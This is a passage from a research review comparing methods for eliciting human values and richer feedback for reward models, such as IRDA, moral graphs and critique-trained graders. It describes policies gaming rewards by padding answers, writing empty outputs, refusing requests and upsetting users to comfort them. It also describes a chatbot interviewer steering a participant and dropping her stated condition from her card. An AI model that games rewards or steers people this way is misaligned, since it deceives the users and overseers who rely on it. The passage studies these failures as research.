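| Method | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
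| Neural network for each person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone, 30 labels per person | 48% | 77% |

Individual dialogue was most useful where people disagreed. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only two participants used the same set. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. Others considered whether it picked up garbage before taking apples, or excused it for trespassing if another agent had trespassed first. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, even with 630 examples.

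IRDA was much less successful on the car dilemmas. It beat the baseline by 12 percentage points, but the baseline was barely better than guessing and the result was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Both networks in the table, which received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers, did far better than IRDA. Another pair of networks, which were given images instead, scored 67% with individual training and 77% with everyone's labels.

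Blair and colleagues emphasise that IRDA needs few examples per person (four in the first study and six in the second). But the dialogue took an average of 16 minutes in the first study and over 18 in the second. At the pace people labelled scenarios, 30 labels would take about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second. On the car dilemmas, plain labelling therefore gave a better reward model in less than half the time. The comparison slightly favours labelling, because participants had already practised during the dialogue.

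The comparison with the language-model baseline has a more serious weakness, because participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue and the baseline lacked their reflections. If the system suggests that picking up garbage matters, and the participant agrees and judges later episodes by that standard, IRDA will predict the labels better partly because its suggestion influenced them. At least five of the 21 participants in the first study said the system's suggestions had made them reconsider or narrow their definition of respect. IRDA's reward model also had more text from each person than the baseline did.

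Changes of mind probably explain less of the gain on the car dilemmas, where only one person in nine chose to go back and rejudge the first examples. Blair and colleagues argue that reflection can help people communicate even when their views stay the same. That is plausible, but testing it would require a baseline in which people spent the same time explaining more examples. Asking participants to label the scenarios before and after the dialogue would also show how much it changed their views.

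### Interviews about what matters

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used interviews to build a shared account of many people's values. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, they think preferences are a poor substitute for values. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria people use to make choices that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for one that is open and intimate enough for a real conversation. That intimacy reflects something the person values in itself, whereas the restaurant's opening hours matter only as a means of having dinner.

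The Moral Graph Elicitation method starts with a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. Participants picked one of three scenarios: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, or someone asking which weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked them what ChatGPT should consider when answering.

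If a participant replied with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it. The aim was to find out what the participant paid attention to when choosing.

The system summarised the result on a "values card", with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to pay attention to. The cards can distinguish values that share a name. For example, honesty can mean noticing doubts about a claim and the limits of one's evidence, choosing words that the listener won't misinterpret, or speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. 97% of participants ended up with a card, which they could edit.

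### Which value is wiser?

Next, participants judged whether moving from one value to another would make someone wiser. In this sense, a person becomes wiser if the new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one, or balances it with other important values, so that they no longer need the old value in that situation.

GPT-4 wrote short stories about imaginary people making such changes. In the homework example, someone who values instilling discipline comes to value igniting curiosity instead. According to the story, both values aim at a sense of achievement, and curiosity can be the more powerful way to reach it. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

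When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the wiser one for that kind of situation. The result is the moral graph. They ranked its values with PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages by their links. A value gains more from beating a highly ranked value than from beating an obscure one. In this invented example, the scores use the algorithm's usual settings:

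| Value | Wiser than | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Three values that beat nothing | 0.53 |
| B | Value A only | 0.60 |
| C | Two values that beat nothing | 0.41 |

B ranks first with a single win because it inherits most of A's support. This lets a value that few people thought of rank first if others recognise it as an improvement. But B's rank depends entirely on one judgement, so a persuasive story about A and B could decide the outcome. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes judgements of wisdom carry over along such chains, and that they have evidence for only one step.

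The study recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The judgements of wisdom formed only one small loop, and the researchers ignored its arrows when they combined the results.

They also looked for signs that the method gives weight to relevant experience. In 60 conversations about abortion, the participant said she had had or considered one. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more judgements came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is how the method should work, but the evidence is one value in one scenario, and that value came up in only 22% of the 60 conversations.

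### What people's approval is worth

In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the result was fair. The researchers also had two groups of 300 people use Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's short statements. Moral Graph Elicitation did better than Polis on every relevant survey question.

The 89% figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes what it measures in two ways. According to the main results, participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and said whether theirs was in a fair position. According to an appendix, the figure is how often people with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value over their own, which is a much bigger concession. If the first description is right, people saw only three values, so they could not have judged whether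 the whole graph was fair.

Feeling represented doesn't prove that a card is accurate either. The system checked each new card against the existing ones, and if it found a match, it showed the participant the existing card instead. About 485 people reached a card but the graph has only 85 values, so roughly 400 must have received a card first written for someone else. That's reasonable if they shared the value, but people also readily accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate. A control group that received cards from unrelated interviews would show how much of the approval came from this effect.

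Participants choosing from a mixed set of cards selected only about 38% as wise to apply to their scenario. The rate was almost the same for cards written about that scenario (38.2%) and cards written about another one (38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could also mean that the cards contain little that is specific to any scenario.

A large majority can endorse a bad standard, so approval can't establish whether the values are good. Also, no one had seen how a model trained on the graph would behave. The researchers accept that full legitimacy would depend on what people thought of that behaviour and its effects on society.

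### Can the interviewer steer the answer?

A transcript in the paper's appendix gives good reason to worry. A Christian participant began by saying abortion was murder. After several questions about her own life and faith, the chatbot offered a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christian users, because encouraging people to follow other religions would violate her own.

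The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. But it had begun by asking her to help decide how ChatGPT should answer questions like the girl's, and the study was combining everyone's values into one graph. She objected again, and after a further explanation she accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting it, but the card shown in the transcript doesn't include that condition.

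Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success because it moved from a slogan to something more personal. But it also removed the participant's verdict on abortion and the limit she placed on the card. This follows partly from how the method defines a value. A person may believe that a rule matters in itself, but the chatbot treats rules as signs of a deeper value and keeps asking until it finds one.

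The stories about wisdom could also steer participants, because each one explains why the change was an improvement. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the result, and that they don't know how easily a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing half the participants an equally well-written story in which the person moves in the opposite direction.

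Comparisons also influence people, through the choice of outputs and the instructions to labellers. Human interviewers steer their subjects too. Conversation has the advantage of leaving a record, so readers can see where the chatbot dismissed an objection, but a developer who kept only the finished cards would lose this record. Interviewing the same people again with a different chatbot would also help. If the two interviews led to different values, the developer would know that the method caused some of the difference.

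### Interviews at scale, and what people do

Long interviews used to be too expensive for large samples. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues (2024) built simulations of individuals from people's reports about themselves. According to *S²-MAS* (2026), a paper on simulated societies, Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans from interviews and surveys, then compared the simulations' answers to new questions with the people's own.

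People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers measured the simulations against each person's consistency. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that the simulations based on interviews reached 85% of that consistency on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a simulation at this level would match about 68% of all their answers.

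This is good evidence that an interview contains information about views the interviewer never asked about. It is weaker evidence that the simulation has captured the person's values, because background facts such as age or religion also predict many survey answers. The paper on European populations uses no interviews, yet reports correctly predicting the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, on kinds of survey its model had been trained on. Predicting how groups differ is a different task from predicting one person's answers, but any claim about what interviews add should still include a comparison with predictions from simpler information about the same people.

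Anthropic has also automated the interviewing. In December 2025, it introduced Anthropic Interviewer, which uses its Claude model to conduct interviews that human researchers can then study. Anthropic (2025) described a test on 1,250 professionals. They were 1,000 workers from various industries, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work, according to The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds*. On 4 December, the company also began inviting some Claude.ai users to take part, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Debuts Interviewer Tool to Understand How People Really Use AI* reported.

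These interviews were about people's experience of AI, but they also offer some evidence on whether people describe their own behaviour accurately. According to the news site Aigazine, workers described 65% of their AI use as augmentation (working with the AI model) and 35% as automation (handing over the task). In Claude's chat logs, the figures were 47% and 49%. The interviews and the logs covered different people, which may explain part of the gap. Workers may also edit an answer after leaving the chat, which the logs wouldn't record. Still, the figures suggest that developers shouldn't rely on people's descriptions of what they do when they could observe it.

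People's behaviour isn't necessarily a better guide to their values than what they say. Someone who says they want to spend less time on their phone, but keeps scrolling, may be describing their values correctly and failing to live up to them. A reward based on their behaviour would encourage the habit they want to break. The woman in the abortion transcript said that she once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but that she had since changed her mind. An interview can record this history but can't establish how she would act now.

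Moral Graph Elicitation tries to connect what people say to what they do by asking about real decisions, but nobody checks their accounts. IRDA goes further by asking people to judge particular cases, but one participant in the car study relied on "first instinct" or "vibes" for several hard dilemmas. A reward built from people's explanations could easily miss whatever guided those decisions.

### Turning a conversation into a score

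None of these studies trained a policy on the results. Blair and colleagues suggest that IRDA's accuracy should carry over to trained agents, because an earlier study of language-model rewards found that agents' accuracy followed that of their reward models. However, Metz and colleagues found a weak relationship between the two, which is a reason for caution.

IRDA's 68% accuracy on respect would leave many errors for a policy to exploit. If the errors were spread evenly, the reward model would reward about a third of disrespectful episodes. An agent that also earned reward for apples could learn to steal them in ways the language model misclassified as respectful. The reward is also only 1 or 0, so clearly respectful behaviour would earn no more than behaviour that barely passed.

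Scoring an answer with a moral graph takes more steps. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest identifying the moral context of a conversation, looking up the highest-ranked value for that context, and then having a person or a language model rate how well the answer follows it. Each step can fail. If mistakes were independent, and the first two steps were each right 90% of the time and the rating 85%, all three would be right only 69% of the time.

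They also suggest generating an answer for each relevant value and training a reward model to prefer the answers that follow wiser values. This turns the graph back into pairwise comparisons. The developer would know the reason for each preference, but the reward model would still have to learn it from the answers.

The same paper argues that a moral graph may reduce over-optimisation, because each value applies only in certain contexts. A policy would have less reason to push one value to an extreme, for example by trying to spark curiosity in someone who is panicking. The researchers accept that over-optimisation could still happen within a context. But a policy trained over whole conversations could also influence which context applies. If it were easier to score well when answering distressed users, the policy might learn to upset people so that it could comfort them.

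They also argue that values are closer than preferences to what people really care about, so optimising for them should do less harm. If the interviews work, they reduce label error. But generalisation error remains, because a model must still judge whether an answer follows the value. One card from the study concerns whether ChatGPT can encourage a person to make their own choice. A policy could learn to repeat "it's your decision" in every answer while giving a one-sided account of the options.

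Testing this would require a trained model. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to fine-tune an open-source model on such data and have crowdworkers evaluate it, within four to six months. The final grant report says the money came from other sources and gives no training results.

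## Do marked errors and written critiques give a more reliable reward than an overall verdict?

Someone reviewing an answer can mark the sentence that is wrong, or write a paragraph about what is good and bad in the answer. Policies trained on either kind of feedback usually do better than policies trained on overall verdicts. It's harder to tell why, because researchers often changed the reward model as well as the feedback. Scoring each sentence separately, or having the reward model write out its reasons before giving a score, may improve results even if people have supplied no extra information.

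### Marking the errors in an answer

An early method of this kind is Fine-Grained RLHF, which Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Annotators read a model's answer to a factual question, together with passages containing the relevant facts, and marked three types of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
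- statements that were false or that the passages didn't support
- missing information

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance model scores each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons, and the factual model scores each whole sentence. Both give +1 if they predict no error and −1 if they predict one. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score.

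A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In ordinary RLHF, the reward for an answer arrives at its last token. In Fine-Grained RLHF, rewards also arrive at the end of each segment, so the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, and $w_k$ is that model's weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ is 1 if token $t$ is the last in the segment and 0 otherwise. The final term is the usual KL penalty, computed for each token $a_t$ given the preceding text $s_t$.

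For example, take an answer of three short sentences with no commas, a completeness score of 0.2, and the weights that Wu and colleagues used (0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness). Leaving out the KL penalty, the rewards are:

| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: relevant and true | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.80 |
| 2: relevant but false | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.20 |
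| 3: true but irrelevant | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.06 | +0.26 |

An overall reward would give the policy 0.86 at the end of the answer, and the policy would need many other answers to learn that the second sentence was the problem. In the table, a true but irrelevant sentence earns 0.2 even without the completeness score, so a policy could increase its reward by padding its answers, though answers in the experiment became only about 5% longer.

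### The same reward, delivered sooner

Wu and colleagues first tested sentence rewards on the simpler task of making the language model GPT-2 less offensive. Their reward came from Perspective, a widely used program that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus the toxicity after it.

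To test the policies, the researchers drew four outputs for each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity among them. That maximum averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Text from the policy trained on sentence rewards was also more fluent than text from the single-reward policy, and almost as fluent as the original model's.

The sentence rewards contained no new information about what people value. Suppose a text's toxicity is 0 at the start, 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second, and still 0.6 after the third. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0, which add up to −0.6, while the single reward for the whole text is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The sum of the sentence rewards is always one point below the single reward, so the two methods rank complete texts identically as long as early and late rewards count equally. The improvement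 must therefore have come from linking each reward to the sentence responsible for it.

The result also gives no evidence about over-optimisation, because Perspective produced both the reward and the test score. If the policy had learned to write insults that Perspective misses, it would still have scored very well on toxicity.

### What the marks added to question answering

For the question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues collected new feedback from people. Workers marked errors in one answer to each question. In a separate task, the same group of workers compared four answers to each question in pairs, making six comparisons. Each task took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes, according to earlier work they cite.

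Detailed feedback cost no more per question than asking workers which answer was better, although it covered only a quarter as many answers. Workers also agreed more often about specific errors than about which answer was better.

The researchers trained one policy on the marked errors and another on the comparisons, and workers then judged both policies' answers to 200 new questions. The policy trained on marked errors made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text than the one trained on comparisons. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and the rest were ties. The policy trained on comparisons made fewer factual errors than the starting model but wrote more irrelevant or repetitive text.

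The advantage was smaller when workers judged overall quality. They preferred the policy trained on marked errors for 61 questions and the policy trained on comparisons for 49. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Even a tie would be a respectable result for marked errors, though, because the other policy was trained on judgements of overall quality.

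The reward model trained on comparisons was also a weak baseline. It predicted people's choices only 57.2% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The completeness model predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time. This may mean that overall verdicts on long answers are hard to learn, as Wu and colleagues believe, but a developer with far more comparisons could train a stronger baseline.

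### Rewards that compete

During training, the relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell first and then rose. A short, direct answer scores well on relevance, and a long one that covers everything scores well on completeness. The policy eventually converged to a balance between the two.

Wu and colleagues then removed one reward model at a time. The first two columns of the table show the share of segments in which the reward models predicted no error, and the third shows the average completeness score.

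| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Facts | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 |
| No factual reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 |

Without the relevance reward, answers became about three quarters longer because the policy copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual reward, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. Both results fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory that optimising a reward worsens whatever it leaves out. Completeness was a partial exception, since it still improved slightly when the policy received no reward for it.

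Marked errors help to explain a verdict, but they leave out the strength of a person's preferences. Annotators marked where the errors were, but not how much worse a false sentence is than an irrelevant one, so the researchers chose the weights themselves. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average length of answers by about a third and reduced the share of sentences that passed the factual model's check from 86% to 76%.

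Wu and colleagues did not measure over-optimisation. They tracked the three learned rewards throughout training, but people judged only the finished policies, so we can't tell whether people's judgements had already peaked, or how much longer the policy could have trained before those judgements got worse.

### From critiques to revised answers

Written critiques can cover problems that no list of error types anticipates. They are harder to use in training, because reinforcement learning needs a number. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* by turning critiques into better examples:

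1. A language model writes a summary, and a person writes a critique of it.
2. The model reads the critique and writes 20 revised summaries.
3. A program picks the revision whose meaning is most similar to the critique, on the assumption that critiques often describe what a good summary would contain.
4. The researchers train a model to imitate the chosen revisions.

The researchers wrote 100 critiques themselves and trained the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 on summaries revised in response to them. In 51% of cases, evaluators preferred its summaries to ones written by Reddit users, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. With only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the benefit of the critiques is plausible but uncertain.

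The method also depends on a capable model. In a test where models had to remove particular words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.7%.

A year later, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with up to 5,000 critiques from hired annotators. The summaries improved steadily with more feedback. But the earlier rule for picking revisions did no better than chance, probably because many annotators write in more varied ways than a few researchers do. Asking a language model which revision best followed the critique beat a random pick 56% of the time, while choosing the longest revision did so 65% of the time.

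Their best system combined both kinds of feedback. The model trained on critiques wrote 64 summaries, and a reward model trained on comparisons picked one. Evaluators preferred the result to strong human-written summaries 50.8% of the time, and the system did better than those using either kind of feedback alone. But the critiques only improved the summaries the reward model had to choose from, so these experiments don't test whether a reward built from critiques resists over-optimisation.

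### A richer reward without richer feedback

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024) describe their method as learning from "language feedback", but they used ordinary comparisons and collected no critiques. They trained the reward model to rewrite each rejected answer as the chosen one and to leave chosen answers as they were.

The reward model scores a new answer by rewriting it. Each token gets +1 until the answer and the rewrite first differ. After that, a token gets −1 if it differs from what the reward model would have written and 0 if it matches.

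This made training less prone to some familiar failures. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on comparisons about safety and measured the helpfulness of its answers with a separate reward model. Helpfulness fell from −2.65 to −12.23 with an ordinary reward model, because the policy learned to refuse requests. With the new method it fell only to −4.03, and GPT-4 also judged the answers to be safer. In a summarisation task where the longer summary was preferred 61% of the time, ordinary RLHF made the summaries noticeably longer, but the new method didn't. The paper reports an average win rate of 76.9%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

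The new reward could also be exploited. When Zhou and colleagues used only the negative scores, Llama 2 wrote nothing in 86% of cases, since an empty answer contains no wrong tokens.

Zhou and colleagues didn't track a gold reward during training, so they produced no over-optimisation curve. But their results, like those of the toxicity experiment, show that changing the form of the reward can help a great deal even when people provide no new information. This bears on the strongest evidence for critiques.

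### An expert with limited time

Some work, such as research or fiction, needs an expert to judge it, and an expert can read only a small fraction of what a policy writes during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) asked how much a policy could learn if the expert wrote critiques of a few thousand outputs and a weaker model graded the rest.

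No human experts took part. A strong language model played the expert, and a smaller model served as both the policy and the proxy reward model. The researchers set up two tasks:

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A story of about 1,000 words | A 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on an AI alignment proposal |
| Policy and proxy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
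| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Training prompts | 500 | About 300 |

For each output, the expert wrote a detailed critique, considered what score to give, and then gave a number from 0 to 100. Opus 4.1's scores were fairly noisy, with a standard deviation of four or five points when it graded the same story repeatedly.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton also trained policies directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 gradings. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured other methods by the performance gap recovered:

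$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score after training on the expert} - \text{starting score}}$$

For stories, a PGR of 35% means a gain of about 14 points, and 80% means a gain of about 31.

The 100% mark is partly a matter of judgement, because Ye and Benton decided by hand when to stop training on the expert's scores. When they continued training, the policies collapsed into writing much the same thing every time. The expert graded each output separately, so even this gold reward gave no credit for variety, which readers of fiction care about.

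### Putting the critiques in the prompt

The simplest way to use critiques is to put what they teach into the proxy's instructions. Ye and Benton gave the expert model ten outputs, each with the expert's own grading and the proxy's, and asked it to write a rubric that would bring the proxy's scores closer to its own. They generated up to 20 rubrics this way and averaged the scores from the best three. (Training on rubrics from other sources has a larger literature of its own.)

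The researchers then trained the policy against this proxy. Every 50 steps, the expert graded 100 new outputs. If the average score had fallen significantly, the researchers collected new critiques of the current policy's outputs and used them to produce new rubrics. They monitored training closely because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

For stories, rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert gradings, compared with 8% for the same proxy without a rubric. Almost all of the gain came in the first round, and later rubrics added little. For research plans, rubrics recovered about 35%, but the proxy without a rubric recovered 39%, so rubrics didn't help.

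The expert spent most of their time choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation. Each rubric drew on ten critiques, while comparing the candidate rubrics required 800 gradings for stories and 960 for plans.

Giving the proxy a few complete gradings as examples worked less well than giving it a rubric. The proxy could agree closely with the expert at first, but the policy over-optimised against it sooner. Using separate examples for each story prompt recovered about 35% of the gap with about 5,000 gradings, but the same approach brought no improvement for research plans.

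Ye and Benton also tested whether it mattered which outputs the expert critiqued. They picked outputs at random, by how much the proxy's repeated gradings varied, or by how far the proxy and expert disagreed. None of these rules made the proxy agree more closely with the expert. Agreement often differed more between two prompts written from the same critiques than between selection rules. But a prompt can incorporate only five to ten critiques, so these results are weak evidence about how to select thousands of them for fine-tuning.

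### Training the grader on critiques

Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. The procedure is a form of iterated RLHF:

1. The expert grades a large batch of outputs from the starting policy.
2. The researchers train the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.
3. The policy trains against the proxy for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert grades outputs from the latest policy, the researchers update the proxy, and the policy continues training.

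| Task | Gradings at the start | Gradings in each later round | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Research plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Research plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% |

For stories, Ye and Benton recovered the whole gap with a third of the gradings that training directly on the expert's scores required, and recovered 80% of it with as few as a twentieth. For research plans, they recovered the whole gap with a tenth. The smaller story runs fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds, which different settings might have prevented.

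These are still large numbers for human experts. If an editor needed 15 minutes to read and critique a story, the smallest run would take 750 hours at the start and 375 more for each later round. Starting with far fewer would be risky, because fine-tuning on a small batch made the proxy agree with the expert less than it had before any training.

A separate test on stories showed that the later rounds mattered. The researchers trained a fresh policy against the proxy from each round. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one from the first round didn't. All of them matched the expert's judgments about equally well on the starting policy's stories. The difference appeared only after several hundred training steps, when the policy was writing kinds of stories that weren't in the first proxy's training data.

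### Scores with and without reasons

In the most important comparison, Ye and Benton discarded the critiques. They gave the proxy an extra layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict the expert's score for each story. They used as many gradings as in the largest run in the table above.

In every round, the policy over-optimised against this proxy within 200 steps. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again on the latest stories, but the agreement soon collapsed and the expert's scores fell. The proxy trained on full critiques was much more robust. Its rounds lasted 800 steps, and the policy recovered the whole gap.

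This is direct evidence on the second claim for richer feedback, that a policy can train harder against the resulting reward before its outputs get worse. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Ye and Benton tracked a gold reward during training and saw where it fell.

But the two proxies also differed in how they produced their scores. The one trained on critiques wrote out its reasoning about a story before scoring it, while the other had to produce a number immediately through a new layer. If reasoning makes a grader harder to exploit, the critique-trained proxy would have an advantage even if it had learned nothing from the expert's critiques. Zhou and colleagues reduced exploitation by changing only the form of the reward model, which makes this a serious possibility.

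Training steps are also an imperfect measure of optimisation. Ye and Benton used no KL penalty for stories, so nothing held the policy near its starting point. If the score-only reward changed the policy faster, the policy might have peaked after fewer steps but at a similar divergence from that starting point. Ye and Benton made this comparison only for stories and ran each method only once or twice.

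Another experiment offers some support for the critiques themselves. The researchers showed the proxy the expert's critique of a story and had it write its own grading. They threw out gradings that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy to produce the rest without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap whether the proxy wrote its gradings from the critique and the score or from the critique alone, as much as training on the same amount of data with full gradings.

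Experts may therefore not need to give scores, which would suit those who find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to choose between a score of 62 and 67. This doesn't show that scores are uninformative, since a critique that calls a story clichéd and incoherent already indicates roughly what score it would get.

### Predicting which rewards will last

It would save a lot of training if a developer could tell in advance which proxy would hold up. Ye and Benton compared proxies by how well they ranked outputs for the same prompt. An output's advantage, $A$, is its score minus the average score for that prompt, and their measure is the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the expert's:

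$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{exp}} A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{exp}} \mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}\right]$$

Suppose the expert gives four stories 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the proxy gives them 70, 75, 85 and 90. The proxy's scores are 20 to 30 points too high, but their correlation with the expert's scores is 0.99, so the policy would still learn to favour the right stories.

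The measure rests on an approximation. If a training step changes each output's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage, the expected expert score changes by

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{exp}} A_{\text{pr}}]$$

where $R_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's score and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The change is positive when the proxy's advantages and the expert's scores tend to rise together.

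Among proxies built in the same way, those with a higher initial correlation usually led to better policies. When used to forecast a whole run, the approximation nearly always predicted improvement, even when the expert's scores were already falling. Ye and Benton suspect that sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long stories, explain part of this error.

Rare outputs may help explain why a good correlation gives little warning. Suppose ordinary stories contribute +20 to the average product of the two advantages. One story in 1,000 rambles, and the proxy rates it 30 points above average while the expert rates it 40 points below. Such stories contribute only −1.2, so the proxy still looks good. Training makes them more common. If they became one in ten and their advantages stayed the same, they would contribute −120. A developer who checks the correlation only at the start would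 miss this change, and each precise measurement takes about 1,000 expert gradings.

### What a simulated expert leaves out

Ye and Benton acknowledge that a language model is a simplified substitute for a human expert, whose preferences may vary more. As in Gao's experiments, the same model supplied both the feedback and the final score, so label error was zero by definition. If Opus 4.1 overrates a style of prose, a policy that learned to imitate that style would count as a success.

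Critiques may also be easier for a proxy to learn from when another language model writes them. For research plans, the expert and the proxy were both Claude models, which may share habits of judgement. That could partly explain why the untrained proxy already recovered 39% of the gap on that task. Human critiques are shorter, less consistent and sometimes wrong, and a human expert might not explain the features of a story that affected the verdict most.

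### Human critiques for a judge that already reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), addresses both the lack of humans and the problem of the reward model's form. The researchers trained language models as judges that critique two answers and then pick the better one. One version learned only from people's choices, while the other also learned from the reasons people wrote for them. Both judges reasoned before deciding, so the main difference between them was whether they had learned from human critiques.

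The researchers were concerned that a judge can be right for the wrong reasons. With only two options, a guess is right half the time, and training on choices rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument. The researchers compared judges' critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3, a dataset of comparisons that includes people's written reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique was flawed in 26% of cases, compared with 44% for a smaller specialised judge.

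"Flawed" means that the judge's critique didn't match the main points in the human one, so a critique could be counted as flawed even if it made a good point that the human reviewer missed. Wang and colleagues checked this measure against 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. When Gemini compared the critiques with the main human points, its assessments agreed with the labels 92% of the time. When Gemini didn't see the human critiques, agreement was only 73%. The human critiques therefore contained information that a strong model did not reliably produce on its own, although 49 cases is a small sample.

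During training, a judge received the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if its output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if it picks the wrong answer} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{critique}} & \text{if it picks the right answer} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{critique}}$ is 1 if the critique matches the human one closely enough and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. A judge that picked the wrong answer got no credit for its critique. When the researchers dropped this rule, accuracy fell.

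Only 36,000 of the 164,000 comparisons in the main experiment came with human critiques. For the rest, another reward model predicted how well the judge's critique would have matched a human's. The researchers kept retraining this model as the judge's critiques changed. In a smaller experiment, the retrained model worked about as well as having human critiques for all the comparisons. A version they trained only once became less accurate as training went on.

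Critiques made the judges more accurate, but by less than the paper claims. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8% on seven benchmarks with critiques and 61.6% without. The seven scores it lists for the judge with critiques average 63.4%, so the gain is about two points, not three. The judge with critiques scored higher on all seven benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues also ran a more important test, in which they trained a policy with each judge for 100 steps and had four other language models compare the results. On average, the policy trained with the critique-taught judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%. It won more often than it lost with each of the four models, by 5 to 23 percentage points. Its answers were also shorter, so a bias towards longer answers doesn't explain the result.

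This makes it more likely that critiques themselves contributed to Ye and Benton's result. But Wang and colleagues didn't track the policies' quality over a longer run, so their results can't show that over-optimisation started later. A reward that produces a better policy after 100 steps can still fail just as badly after 1,000. The final comparison also involved no people.

### When matching the critique becomes the goal

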